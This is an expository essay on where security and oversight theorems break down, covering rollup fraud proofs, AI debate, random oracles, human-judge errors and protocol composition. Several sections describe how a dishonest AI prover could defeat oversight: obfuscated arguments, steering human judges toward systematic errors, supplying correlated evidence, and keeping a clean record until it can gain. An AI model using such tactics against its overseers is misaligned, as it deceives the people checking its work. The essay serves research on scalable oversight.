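Optimism, another large rollup, opened its dispute system to everyone in June 2024 and closed it two months later (The Block, *Optimism Foundation disables permissionless fraud proofs, plans hard fork following security audits*, 2024). *Upgrade Proposal #10*, which Mofi wrote for the development company OP Labs, explained that three outside audits had found vulnerabilities. Until the developers fixed them, only a trusted operator could propose results. Nobody had exploited the vulnerabilities, and according to OP Labs users' money was never at risk.

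Some of the flaws were ordinary bugs. One let an attacker defeat a valid claim with a record of the computation that ran one block too far. Another could make an honest challenger run out of time and lose the deposit, even if they knew exactly what to do. A challenger who entered late could inherit a clock with little time left, so the system granted an extension. But some final moves depended on a large piece of data that had to go through its own waiting period, which was longer than the extension. The dispute as a whole still ended correctly, so a theorem about its outcome would not have covered the challenger's loss, even though such losses give honest people less reason to challenge false claims again.

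A later post, *Disclosing two fault proof system vulnerabilities*, describes steps that an honest challenger could not have proved at all, even though the correct strategy required proving them. An attacker could give a certain operation an enormous input. The rollup ignored the excess, but a challenger had to submit the whole input to Ethereum, where it exceeded the limit on a transaction. The attack would have required about 300 ETH (Ethereum's currency) in deposits, and the operators could have cancelled the dispute. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

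The last two cases also count as implementations that depart from the protocol, since the abstract protocol has no oversized inputs or conflicting timers. In every rollup dispute, an honest party with enough computing power can at least work out which claim is false, but an honest debater sometimes can't.

### Errors that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people about physics problems. The judges had to pass a test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they couldn't work out the answers themselves. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, they made debaters state their claims in a fixed format to stop them dodging questions, and added cross-examination to stop them changing what their words meant. Cross-examination is meant to question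 a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate. People can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point answered instead.

Researchers found no debate rule that stops the obfuscated argument, a long argument with a few false steps. Both debaters know its conclusion is false, but neither can tell which steps are wrong. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being false. If he disputes one, he will probably pick a true one and lose.

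Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself, but nobody has announced what they are. Alice claims that it has no such factors. She picks a number X and makes two claims:

1. There is no factor below X.
2. There is no factor of X or above.

Bob knows that at least one claim is false. If he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number by repeating the process on smaller and smaller ranges. In the debate about primes below 16, he could count the primes in each half himself. Here the smaller factor is below 2^1024, and if he guesses at each halving, he finds it with probability 1/2^1024.

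Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a good judge. Bob could explain that his own proof, which relies on a primality test, is much easier to check than a search for factors. They give a general recipe that doesn't depend on factoring. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false statement F. She picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and makes two claims, "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one is false, but nobody knows which. She can then defend each claim with two more:

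| Claim she defends | First supporting claim | Second supporting claim |
|---|---|---|
| A | If B, then A | If "if B, then A", then A |
| If A, then F | If C, then "if A, then F" | If "if C, then 'if A, then F'", then "if A, then F" |

B and C are also statements that nobody can decide. Exactly one of the four supporting claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten such splits, Alice has 1,024 claims, and 1,023 of them are true.

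In ordinary language, the debater repeatedly assumes relevant claims that would be true if her answer were right and would each have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. Barnes and Christiano thought people could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. Their evidence is limited because they had not systematically tested whether other experts, new to the arguments, could find the error. The trick was also less clearly useful in free-form debates, because a dishonest debater already had many other ways to confuse the judge.

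The judge can't reject every long argument in which each step matters, because honest ones may look the same. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out for comparison, less than half of the argument tree contained around 30 statements, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single statement to favour the honest side. Any step the judge checks will be true in an honest argument and almost always true in an obfuscated one.

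Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could verify. This reduces the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems where a prover writes out one proof of polynomial length and a verifier, who may toss coins, checks it. Doubly-efficient debate accepts that restriction by making Alice write out her whole argument.

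### Letting the honest debater be uncertain

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep the short debates without requiring Bob to find the error. Alice is now the prover. Bob, the estimator, only assigns probabilities. Let d be the number of levels at which Alice splits a claim, and q the number of parts in each split. The debate runs as follows:

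1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with Bob's probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice earns r^(d+1) if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, about right or too high. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability to every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
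4. A trusted random draw picks one combination according to those probabilities. The result M is 1 if that combination would make the current claim true, and 0 otherwise.
5. Alice earns r^k × a × (M − p). Here k counts down from d, p is Bob's earlier probability for the current claim, and a is +1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right".
6. Alice chooses one subclaim. It becomes the current claim, Bob's probability for it becomes the new p, and the next round begins.
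7. When k reaches 0, human judgement takes the place of M. A copy of Alice that has seen none of the debate supplies the evidence to judge.

Bob loses whatever Alice earns. The number r is 1/ρ, where ρ measures how sensitive a claim is to errors about its parts. With ρ = 2, each round is worth twice as much as the one before.

In earlier versions of debate, Bob had to choose the branch that contained the error. Now Alice chooses, and she gains only if she knows whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. Suppose she defends a false claim by splitting it into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0. He then says that exactly one part is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so every part has a 90% probability of being true.

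These estimates fit together, because every combination that Bob considers possible makes the main claim false. Alice therefore earns nothing in that round. If she now picks a part and says that 90% is too low, she is right nine times in ten, by 0.1, and wrong one time in ten, by 0.9. Her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

If she splits that part into ten and hides the error again, Bob can spread his doubt further by giving each new part a 1% chance of being false, without having to find the error. With q parts per split, his estimate for a true part is off by 1/q after one split and 1/q² after two.

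Step 3 requires Bob to give probabilities to combinations. If he had treated the ten parts as independent, his 90% estimates would have implied that the main claim was true with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Alice could then have profited by saying that his original estimate of 0 was too low.

### What the theorem guarantees

Under the completeness guarantee, an honest Alice can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on most questions, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. The guarantee assumes that she can answer every subclaim correctly and that her argument is stable, meaning that small errors about its parts change its conclusion only slightly. If Bob denies a true claim, he must either keep denying true subclaims until a person contradicts him, or start telling the truth and contradict himself. Later rewards are larger, so he loses more by being caught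 late than he gained at the start.

Without stability, an honest Alice can do almost as badly as a liar. Suppose the main claim needs all ten parts to be true, and they are. Let ρ = 2, and let one unit be the starting reward she loses through Bob's denial. Bob again says that exactly one part is false. If he tells the truth from then on, she can correct him by only 0.1 in a round worth four units, so she gets back 0.4 units. If he first spreads his doubt over one more level, she gets back 0.08. The protocol can't distinguish this honest argument from an obfuscated one, so it rejects both.

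Soundness doesn't require stability. For every strategy that Alice might use, some estimator of limited size holds her average reward to at most

(the share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small margin of error. This is a guarantee about averages over a set of questions, and it doesn't promise the right verdict in any particular debate.

The estimator's size is at most of the order of

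q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²,

where n is the length of the question in bits. The estimator is a circuit, and each of its gates may consult Alice's own strategy. Bob therefore has to know whatever Alice knows, and a Bob built from a weaker model has no such guarantee.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's because, for a fixed q, the bound grows only polynomially in the other quantities, but it can still be very large. With five parts per split, three levels, questions of 1,000 bits and ρ = 2, η must be 1/320 for the theorem to guarantee that Alice answers more than 75% of questions correctly at equilibrium. The formula then gives about 1.5 × 10^14 gates, before any constant factor. More parts may be necessary to make an argument stable, but each additional part multiplies the exponential term by eight.

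BoLD's designers wanted attackers to spend ten times as much as the honest side. In prover-estimator debate, the honest estimator may need far more computation than the dishonest prover. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which funds research on such protocols, lists reducing this disadvantage as an open problem.

### A strategy that exists but that nobody can compute

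Even an overseer who could run a circuit of that size would not know how to build it. The soundness proof constructs Bob in stages. He starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. If a test built from Alice's abilities can tell samples of his answers from samples of the true ones, the proof adjusts his probabilities to make that test less effective, then repeats the step with another test. After on the order of 2^q/δ² adjustments, no such test has an advantage of δ or more. Alice can then no longer find errors in Bob's estimates that would earn her a significant average reward. The finished circuit is fairly small because it only has to repeat the adjustments.

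But choosing each adjustment requires the true answers to the subclaims, and in an obfuscated argument nobody can feasibly work those out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their algorithm "cannot be run" because it needs exponential computation. Their theorem shows that a good Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him, just as the factors of RSA-2048 exist but nobody has a practical way to compute them.

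This makes the result weaker than the one for refereed delegation, where the honest server has to run the program and report its states. AISI thinks the exponential step is "likely necessary" for a proof of this kind. It invites researchers to prove that, find a counterexample, or identify natural assumptions under which a polynomial-time construction would work. Training might produce a good estimator by some other route, but the soundness theorem does not guarantee this.

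### How much the result changes

Barnes was impressed by the technical work but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts. Barnes had always seen the problem as one of completeness. An overseer can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but that also means ignoring honest arguments of the same shape. Barnes didn't think the new protocol solved the physics examples from 2020, and found the paper's title a bit misleading. The July 2026 version keeps the title, though its abstract contains only the weaker claim that the protocol will "mitigate" the problem.

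The authors' side replied that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had probably not seen them purely as a completeness problem, so the result should be significant news to them. The authors' side also asked whether Barnes's real concern was that the proof establishes only that a small Bob exists, which might be too weak to matter in practice. The authors acknowledge that they have shown one route to stable arguments but have not settled whether most questions have them.

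Barnes is right about the arguments that caused the trouble in 2020, because a long chain in which every step matters is unstable. But the protocol achieves more than a policy of ignoring suspicious arguments, since it can reward an honest prover who has a stable argument without making a person read it all. The argument for a finding supported by many independent studies might be stable. But AISI expects most real computations to contain at least one unstable point. For example, an AI system might first spell out what a vague question means and then present plenty of evidence, and a mistake in the first step would make all the evidence irrelevant.

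Both sides want experiments with well-trained human judges who study each debate closely. The authors' side thinks most experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect obfuscation at all, so it remains unclear how often a capable debater could use it on questions that people need answered.

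## Ideal components: random oracles and human judges

A theorem can also idealise a component that everyone in the protocol relies on. In cryptography this is often a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits. In the oversight theorems it is the human judge. Proofs treat both as oracles, but anyone can read the code of a real hash function, and real judges make mistakes.

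### Hash functions as random oracles

In the random oracle model, everyone, including the attacker, can query one function chosen at random from all possible functions. A new input returns a fresh random string, and a repeated input returns the same string as before. Designers prove their protocol secure in this setting, then replace the oracle with a real hash function. Bellare and Rogaway, who set out the method in 1993, warned that such a proof doesn't guarantee that the finished protocol is secure.

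Designers like the model because a random function has no structure for an attacker to exploit. Someone looking for an input that produces a particular 256-bit output can only guess, and q guesses succeed with probability at most q/2^256. Protocols designed this way are also simple and fast. Many cryptographers came to believe that a proof in this model ruled out structural flaws, so that any successful attack would have to exploit a weakness in the specific hash function used.

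Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (2008; first presented in 1998), proved them wrong. They took a secure signature scheme and added an instruction. Before signing a message π, the signer treats it as a computer program, runs it on its own text, and compares the result with the oracle's answer about the same text:

if π(π) = O(π), reveal the secret key; otherwise sign π as usual.

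This is harmless with a random oracle, because any program the attacker submits outputs one particular string, and the oracle's answer matches it with probability 1/2^256. Once the designer replaces the oracle with a real hash function h, the attacker can submit the code of h. Both sides of the comparison are then h applied to its own code, so they always match and the signer reveals the key. Choosing a better hash function doesn't help, because the attacker can submit its code too.

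The signer might not have time to run whatever program arrives. Canetti and colleagues solved this by having the attacker attach a short proof that the two strings match, which the signer can check quickly. The break counts as a case of an unrealistic assumption, because the attacker only asks for signatures, as the theorem allows, and the attack fails if the hash function is a random oracle.

Nobody would deliberately build such a scheme, and its inventors call it "unnatural". They showed that someone could alter practically any scheme in this way without weakening its proof, but they didn't claim that any published scheme had the same flaw.

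They disagreed about what followed and printed three separate conclusions. Canetti considered the random oracle a bad abstraction. With an ordinary reduction, anyone who breaks a protocol also solves a well-studied hard problem, but someone who breaks the version with a real hash function may not have solved any such problem. Goldreich accepted the model as a sanity check that can eliminate bad designs, but advised against publishing such proofs for the time being because too many readers misunderstood them. Halevi still preferred that standards use schemes with such a proof over schemes without one. He offered two serious explanations for the method's apparent success. Either the published schemes share some helpful feature that nobody has identified, or some are insecure and the attacks are harder to find.

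### Replacing the verifier's questions with hash values

In 2025 an attack on a standard proof system gave some support to Halevi's second explanation. The attack concerns the Fiat-Shamir transformation, which turns an interactive proof into a document anyone can check later. The prover generates the verifier's random questions himself by hashing his earlier messages.

The smart card that proves it knows a secret number s can use a hash function to sign a message. Instead of sending one square and waiting for the verifier's random bit, the card prepares 128 squares, hashes them together with the message, and uses 128 bits of the hash as the questions. The squares and replies together form the signature. A forger who doesn't know s can prepare for only one pattern of questions, so each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2^128.

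The protocol now needs many more questions, because a forger can retry in private. With twenty questions, only one in a million impostors would fool a live verifier, but a forger with a computer would succeed after about a million attempts. The hash must also cover the squares. Otherwise, the forger can learn the questions first and choose squares to suit them. Programmers have made mistakes of this kind in real systems, so those implementations departed from the protocol.

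The 2025 attack needs no such mistake. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, in *How to Prove False Statements*, attacked a widely studied proof system based on GKR, a protocol named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. It lets a prover show that a program produces a certain output. Suppose, in a simplified version, that the program outputs two numbers, a and b, and the prover claims that both are 0. The verifier draws a line through them,

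f(t) = a(1 − t) + bt,

picks a random number r from an enormous range, and uses the rest of the protocol to check that f(r) = 0. If a or b is not 0, the line reaches zero at one point at most, so a random r almost certainly exposes the lie.

After the Fiat-Shamir transformation, r is a hash of things the prover has already fixed, including a commitment to the program's private input. The attacker writes a program that computes this hash for itself and then outputs a = r and b = r − 1. This gives

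f(r) = r(1 − r) + (r − 1)r = 0.

The two outputs always differ by 1, so they can't both be 0, but the check succeeds. Khovratovich and his co-authors showed that such a program exists for any hash function the designer chooses. They also showed that, for any program and any false output, an attacker can write a second program that computes the same results as the first and get the false output accepted for it.

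The security proof in the random oracle model is still correct, but it doesn't cover a program that contains the hash function's code, because a random oracle has no code. Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the situations where the attack works still highly contrived, but thinks the result rules out a general security proof for Fiat-Shamir. The attack poses little risk to people who write their own programs, but more to a service that checks proofs about programs submitted by strangers.

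### Why human judgement breaks some proofs

The hash function causes problems because it has code, whereas human judgement causes problems because nobody can write it down as a formula. Some proofs about provers and verifiers rely on the internal details of the computation, so they need such a formula.

The proof that a single prover can convince a verifier about any problem in PSPACE rewrites logic as arithmetic. "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These expressions give the usual results when x and y are 0 or 1, but the verifier can also try other numbers, such as 57, to catch a lying prover. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a false claim about the formula almost always fails at a random number.

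Now suppose one step of the computation asks a person whether passage x of a contract is fair. Only passages 0 and 1 exist, but the verifier needs an answer about passage 57. She could define an answer by drawing a line through the two real ones. But if passages have numbers n bits long, the same method uses all 2^n real answers, and she can't collect them herself or trust the prover to collect them.

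A relativising proof still holds whatever oracle the parties can query. The single-prover proof doesn't relativise, and no other proof could extend the theorem to every oracle. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) cites a 1994 result that, relative to a random oracle, with probability 1 some problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory has no interactive proof. The debate theorem does relativise, because the debaters take turns choosing statements and the judge asks the oracle only questions it can answer.

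AISI's alignment team has proposed, as a heuristic, that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, cite this heuristic as the reason researchers turned to debate. It makes sense when the final authority is a person, but doesn't apply when the check can be written as a program, as Amit and colleagues require for self-proving models. Relativising also isn't enough to make a result safe, because the theorem assumes an oracle that never gives a wrong answer.

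### The limit on cheap checking

For some computations, even a relativising protocol with a single prover can't save the verifier much work. Barbara and colleagues proved that for some computations that make t queries to a random oracle, the verifier's own number of queries must grow in proportion to t. This holds even if the verifier and prover exchange many messages, and even if the verifier only has to resist provers with limited computing power.

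For an idea of the proof, suppose a computation asks a million yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is even. The true number is odd. A dishonest prover picks one question at random, pretends its answer is the opposite, and otherwise runs the honest prover's program. Unless the verifier asks that question, she sees exactly what an honest prover would have shown her if the number had been even. If she makes 100 queries, she asks it with probability at most 1 in 10,000. So she must either accept the lie or reject honest provers too.

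The theorem shows that any efficient protocol for checking human judgement has to assume something beyond access to the answers. It doesn't rule out such protocols, because one answer from a random oracle reveals nothing about any other, while a person who objects to one unfair clause will probably object to a similar one.

Debate assumes that Alice faces an honest opponent, Bob. If Alice lied on a question, Bob would name it and the judge would ask it. Chen and colleagues object that this requires two equally able systems with proper incentives to argue, at least one of them truthful. They make a different extra assumption instead.

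### Computations that tolerate a few wrong answers

Chen and colleagues assume a robust computation, much as the rewinding protocol does, and call it ε-robust if it tolerates a share ε of wrong answers, wherever they fall. Their most economical protocol works without rewinding:

1. The prover carries out the computation and commits to the full list of questions and answers with a tree of hashes.
2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that this list leads to the claimed result.
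3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, and the prover reveals them.
4. The verifier puts those questions to the oracle and rejects if any answer differs.

If the prover misreported more than a share ε of the answers, the probability that every check misses this is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is never more than 1/e², or about 13.5%. If the prover misreported less than that, the result is still right. For a computation that tolerates 5% wrong answers, the verifier needs 40 checks, whether the computation involves a thousand questions or a million. With 200 checks, the probability of missing the misreported answers falls to about one in 28,000.

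The difficulty is finding robust tasks. Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is natural where people supply the answers, because people make mistakes and a result that one mistake could overturn would mean little. But overseers often care about exactly such results, since one unfair clause can ruin a contract and one security hole can ruin a program.

Chen and her co-authors suggest that redundancy, such as taking the majority answer from several people, could make many tasks robust. This protects against scattered human errors, but much less against a dishonest prover. Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages, the computation asks 11 people about each, and the contract passes only if every majority approves. A prover can hide one bad passage by misreporting at most six of the 11,000 answers. The computation therefore tolerates no more than five wrong answers wherever they fall, so ε is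 5/11,000 and the protocol needs 4,400 checks. The verifier would do better to have someone read all 1,000 passages once. Asking more people doesn't help, because the total number of answers grows as fast as the number the prover must misreport. Turning redundancy into robustness would take a cleverer method, which Chen and her co-authors list as an open problem.

They also have a protocol for oracles with a strong mathematical structure. If the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, the verifier needs only one query and the computation doesn't have to be robust. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all the questions and another that encodes all the answers, and the verifier compares them with the oracle at a random point. A database can be converted into such an oracle, but a person can't, because querying the random point would again mean asking a question like the one about passage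 57.

### Signed answers

The verifier has to repeat queries because she can't otherwise tell a real answer from an invented one. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) have the oracle sign each answer together with its question, so the verifier never needs to query it. The prover collects the signed answers and gives a short proof that it has a record in which every signature is valid and the answers lead to the claimed result. This works for every computation, robust or not, and requires only one prover and no honest opponent. It assumes collision-resistant hash functions, for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash.

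Their main purpose was privacy. A company might want to prove that a secret molecule passed certain laboratory tests without revealing its structure. Chiesa and colleagues proved that no protocol can do this for every computation that uses an ordinary oracle, even if the verifier does as much work as the computation itself. She can't tell whether the test results are real unless she asks the oracle about the molecule, and to ask, she has to know what the molecule is. Adding a debate opponent doesn't solve this problem, but having the oracle sign its answers does.

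The new requirement is a trusted signer, who must sign only genuine answers and keep the signing key secret. The signer could be the laboratory for a laboratory test, or a piece of secure hardware for a database. For human judgement, the signer is the person who judges, which limits how useful the method is for oversight. In doubly-efficient debate and the robust protocol, the AI system can predict what people would say, and the verifier asks real people only a few questions. For a task with 1,000 questions, debate may need a human answer about one disputed step, and a robust computation with ε = 5% needs 40 answers. The signed version needs all 1,000, except any already signed for earlier tasks, because a trusted signer will not sign a prediction.

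Signed answers also give a prover a new way to cheat if people's answers vary. The theorem treats the oracle as a fixed function, so asking again gives the same answer. Suppose instead that a reviewer approves a bad passage one time in ten. A prover who submits it 22 times has a 90% chance of getting at least one signed approval and can throw away the refusals. The signers could keep a record of past questions and refuse to judge the same one twice, but a prover might get round that by changing a few words.

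### When people are wrong in the same way

Random human error is easier to handle than systematic error. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Hilton and Irving, 2025) models the checking procedure as a machine M that queries a human oracle H, whose answers follow a probability distribution. The safety claim is about the combined system M(H), so M has to work despite H's errors. If 10% of people misjudge a step, M can query more people and take the majority answer, but if 60% misjudge it, the majority of a thousand answers will almost certainly be wrong.

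Hilton and Irving consider strengthening debate for cases where people make few errors but it isn't known where. They also ask which distribution of questions to measure the errors against. Suppose people systematically misjudge one question in a thousand. A task with 5,000 steps then has about five vulnerable steps. In the simplest doubly-efficient debate, the verdict depends on one step that Bob selects. If a dishonest Bob can predict human errors, he can defeat an honest Alice by picking a correct step that people will reject. The error rate on the questions that reach the judge can therefore be far higher than the 0.1% measured over all questions.

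A robust computation is less vulnerable, because the verifier selects the questions at random and the computation can tolerate five errors in 5,000. But human errors and the prover's lies count toward the same limit. If the result can withstand 10% wrong answers and people already misjudge 4% of the questions, the prover needs to misreport only a little over 6% to change the result.

| Share of questions people misjudge | Share of lies the verifier must detect | Checks for a 99% chance of detection |
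|---|---|---|
| 0% | More than 10% | 44 |
| 4% | More than 6% | 75 |
| 9% | More than 1% | 459 |

Once people misjudge more than 10%, no amount of checking is enough, because the checks compare the prover's answers with answers from the same people.

This calculation also assumes that the prover didn't write the questions. Chen and colleagues require the verifier to have a description of the computation in advance, and they leave open the case where people don't know how to do the task. An AI system that devises the plan for the task can fill it with questions that people tend to get wrong.

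Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that AI safety research contains many tasks with no clear criteria, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They warn that automating this research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work.

### Eleven judges with one blind spot

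Majority votes reduce human error only if people make different mistakes. Suppose 11 people judge a step, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least six are wrong is

Σ C(11, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(11−k), for k from 6 to 11,

which is about 0.03%. C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 11. If all the errors come instead from one shared blind spot, either everyone is right or everyone is wrong, and the majority is wrong 10% of the time.

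Even a small shared blind spot makes the vote much less reliable. In the middle row of the table, each person is still wrong 10% of the time, but a blind spot affects everyone at once 1% of the time. Their other errors are independent.

| Source of the errors | Majority of 11 wrong | Majority of 101 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.03% | About 10^-22 % |
| Shared blind spot 1% of the time, the rest independent | 1.02% | 1% |
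| All from one shared blind spot | 10% | 10% |

Testing the judges one at a time wouldn't distinguish these cases, since each judge has the same error rate in all three. Shared errors are also easy to produce. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in oversight. If all 11 people see the AI system's answer before they judge it, a tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe could bias all their judgments in the same direction.

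The same problem affects prover-estimator debate, whose completeness guarantee needs stable arguments. One way to make an argument stable is to support each claim with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that querying the oracles can't establish that the evidence is independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a post by a student who says no specialist had checked it, argues that a dishonest prover can supply evidence that all depends on one hidden assumption, while each piece looks as reliable as honest evidence.

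The post measures the damage by an effective sample size. If any two of n votes have correlation ρ in their errors, the votes carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.01, this never exceeds 100, however many votes people add. That figure makes the position look better than it is, because it describes how much the average varies and not how often the majority is wrong. A hundred independent votes, each wrong 10% of the time, would almost never produce a wrong majority. With correlated votes, the worst case as their number grows is

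ρp(1 − p) / (ρp(1 − p) + (½ − p)²),

where p is each vote's error rate. For p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, this is about 0.56%, or one wrong majority in 180. An argument with hundreds of such votes would probably contain a wrong one.

Bowkis and colleagues say that debate and similar protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence. As a partial defence, the student's post suggests estimating ρ from many past debates with the same prover and refusing to rely on a majority when the worst case is too high. This requires a long record of debates whose right answers people later learned, and a dishonest system could keep that record clean until it had something to gain.

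## Protocols that are sound alone and fail in combination

Repeating a check and taking the majority result is as reliable as calculated only if the repetitions don't affect one another. If they do, a protocol can fail even when every judge, hash function and honest party behaves exactly as described in its theorem.

In sequential composition, each run of a protocol ends before the next begins. In parallel composition, several runs send their first messages together, then their second messages, and so on. Concurrent runs can overlap in any order, and the attacker usually controls the timing. A protocol can also be part of a larger system that supplies its inputs and uses its outputs.

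### Two safe protocols that leak a secret together

Goldreich and Krawczyk (1990), in *On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, built two protocols that are each zero-knowledge but reveal a secret when run in parallel. The protocols use a huge number of sets of strings. The prover knows every string in every set. The verifier can't find a string in a given set, or tell one from a random string if she sees it.

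In the first protocol, the prover names a random door and the verifier sends a string. If the string is a password for that door, the prover reveals a secret that she couldn't have computed. In the second, the verifier names a door and the prover sends her a password for it. The first protocol is safe alone because she can't find a password. The second is safe because a password looks like noise, which she could have generated herself. In parallel, she can use one against the other:

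```
protocol 1   prover → verifier :  door i
protocol 2   verifier → prover :  door i
protocol 2   prover → verifier :  a password for door i
protocol 1   verifier → prover :  the same password
protocol 1   prover → verifier :  the secret
```

Running the protocols one after the other would stop this attack. If the first protocol finished before the second began, the password would arrive too late. In the reverse order, she would almost certainly have asked about the wrong door.

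The original definition of zero knowledge didn't guarantee security even when a protocol was run repeatedly in sequence. It required that whatever the verifier learned be useless for her own calculations, but she could still use it in a second run to extract knowledge from a more powerful prover. Later definitions allow the verifier to start with information from elsewhere, and protocols that meet them remain zero knowledge when run in sequence.

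The two protocols are artificial, but Goldreich and Krawczyk also studied proofs like the smart card's, in which the card answers random one-bit questions one at a time. Asking many of these questions at once saves time and makes cheating harder. They showed that the usual kind of security proof can't establish that these parallel versions are zero-knowledge, unless the underlying problem is easy. The parallel versions may still be safe, but showing this would take a different method.

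### Asking all the questions at once

Parallel runs can also weaken soundness. In the grid test, two isolated provers have at most a 0.3% chance of passing 100 rounds played one after another. If the verifier sends all 100 questions together, each prover can base every answer on all the questions it received, so the argument for the 0.3% limit no longer holds.

Feige described a simple game in which this matters. Alice and Bob each receive a random bit. Without communicating, each must name one of the two players and state that player's bit. They win if they give the same answer and it is true. To win, one of them has to guess the other's bit, so they succeed at most half the time.

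If they play two copies at once, they should apparently win both only a quarter of the time. But suppose Alice uses her bit from game 1 in both answers, and Bob uses his bit from game 2:

| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice answers | "Alice's bit is a₁" | "Bob's bit is a₁" |
| Bob answers | "Alice's bit is b₂" | "Bob's bit is b₂" |

If a₁ = b₂, all four statements are true and they win both games; otherwise they lose both. They still win both games half the time, because they arranged for their two guesses to succeed or fail together.

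More copies do eventually help. Raz, in *Parallel Repetition of Two Prover Games*, surveys the results that followed his theorem on the subject. If provers win one copy with probability at most 1 − ε, they win n parallel copies with probability at most

(1 − ε^c)^(Ω(n/s)),

where s is roughly the length of the answers in bits and Ω hides a constant factor. Raz's original proof had c = 32. Holenstein reduced it to 3, and Rao reduced it to 2 and removed s for projection games, in which one prover's answer determines the only acceptable answer from the other. The grid test is a game of this kind. Raz later showed that 2 is the best possible exponent for projection games in general.

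The exponent makes a large difference. Suppose provers can win one copy 99% of the time, and the verifier wants to reduce this to 1%. Ignoring the hidden constant and s, she needs:

| Exponent | Parallel copies |
|---|---|
| 1 (independent copies) | 459 |
| 2 | About 46,000 |
| 3 | About 4.6 million |
| 32 | About 5 × 10^64 |

Parallel repetition can fail altogether when a protocol is sound only against provers with limited computing power. In 1997 Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor, in *Does parallel repetition reduce the error in computationally sound protocols?*, presented four-message protocols whose error doesn't fall. A game with sealed envelopes shows how this can happen:

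1. The verifier seals a random bit in an envelope and gives it to the prover.
2. The prover gives her a sealed envelope of his own.
3. She opens hers.
4. He opens his, and she accepts if the two bits differ.

A real protocol uses encryption to seal the envelopes, so a prover with unlimited computing power could read the contents. A prover who can neither read nor alter them wins a single game half the time. If he plays two games at once, he can send the verifier's envelope from each game back to her as his own in the other. When she opens her envelopes, he learns how to open his copies. He wins both games whenever her two bits differ, which also happens half the time.

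The 1997 protocols have to be made larger to keep the error from falling when more copies are run in parallel. *Parallel Repetition of Computationally Sound Protocols Revisited* (Pietrzak and Wikström, 2010) gives a single eight-message protocol whose error stays above a constant for any polynomial number of copies. *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Any Interactive Argument* (Haitner) shows that a slight change to any such protocol lets parallel repetition reduce the error, though the change slightly weakens soundness. Protocols with only three messages don't need the change.

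Ordinary interactive proofs, with one prover of unlimited power, don't have this problem. The simplest debates should be equally safe when run in parallel, because the judge and an honest debater who treats each debate separately together act as a single verifier. But some versions of debate involve questioning isolated copies of a debater. The dishonest side then consists of several provers, as in Feige's game, and its chance of winning many simultaneous debates may fall much more slowly than multiplying its chances in each one would suggest.

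### Forging a group's signature

A multi-signature is one short signature which shows that every member of a group approved a message. Developers of Bitcoin and other blockchains want such signatures because they save space. Several fast schemes work roughly as follows. Each signer has a secret key x, picks a random number r, and sends a value R that commits to r without revealing it. A hash of the message and everyone's commitments gives a number c, and the signer replies with

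s = r + c × x.

Suppose an attacker joins an honest signer in several sessions at once. He collects the signer's commitments from all of them before he sends his own. By trying different values for his own commitments, he can influence c in each session. If he adds up the signer's replies, he gets

s₁ + s₂ + … = (r₁ + r₂ + …) + (c₁ + c₂ + …) × x.

This has the same form as a reply in a single session. If the sum of the c's equals the hash for some message the signer never saw, the attacker has forged the signer's approval of that message.

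The attack works only if the sessions overlap, because the forged hash depends on all the commitments and the attacker must see every one of them before he settles any c. A signer who finishes each session before starting the next prevents this.

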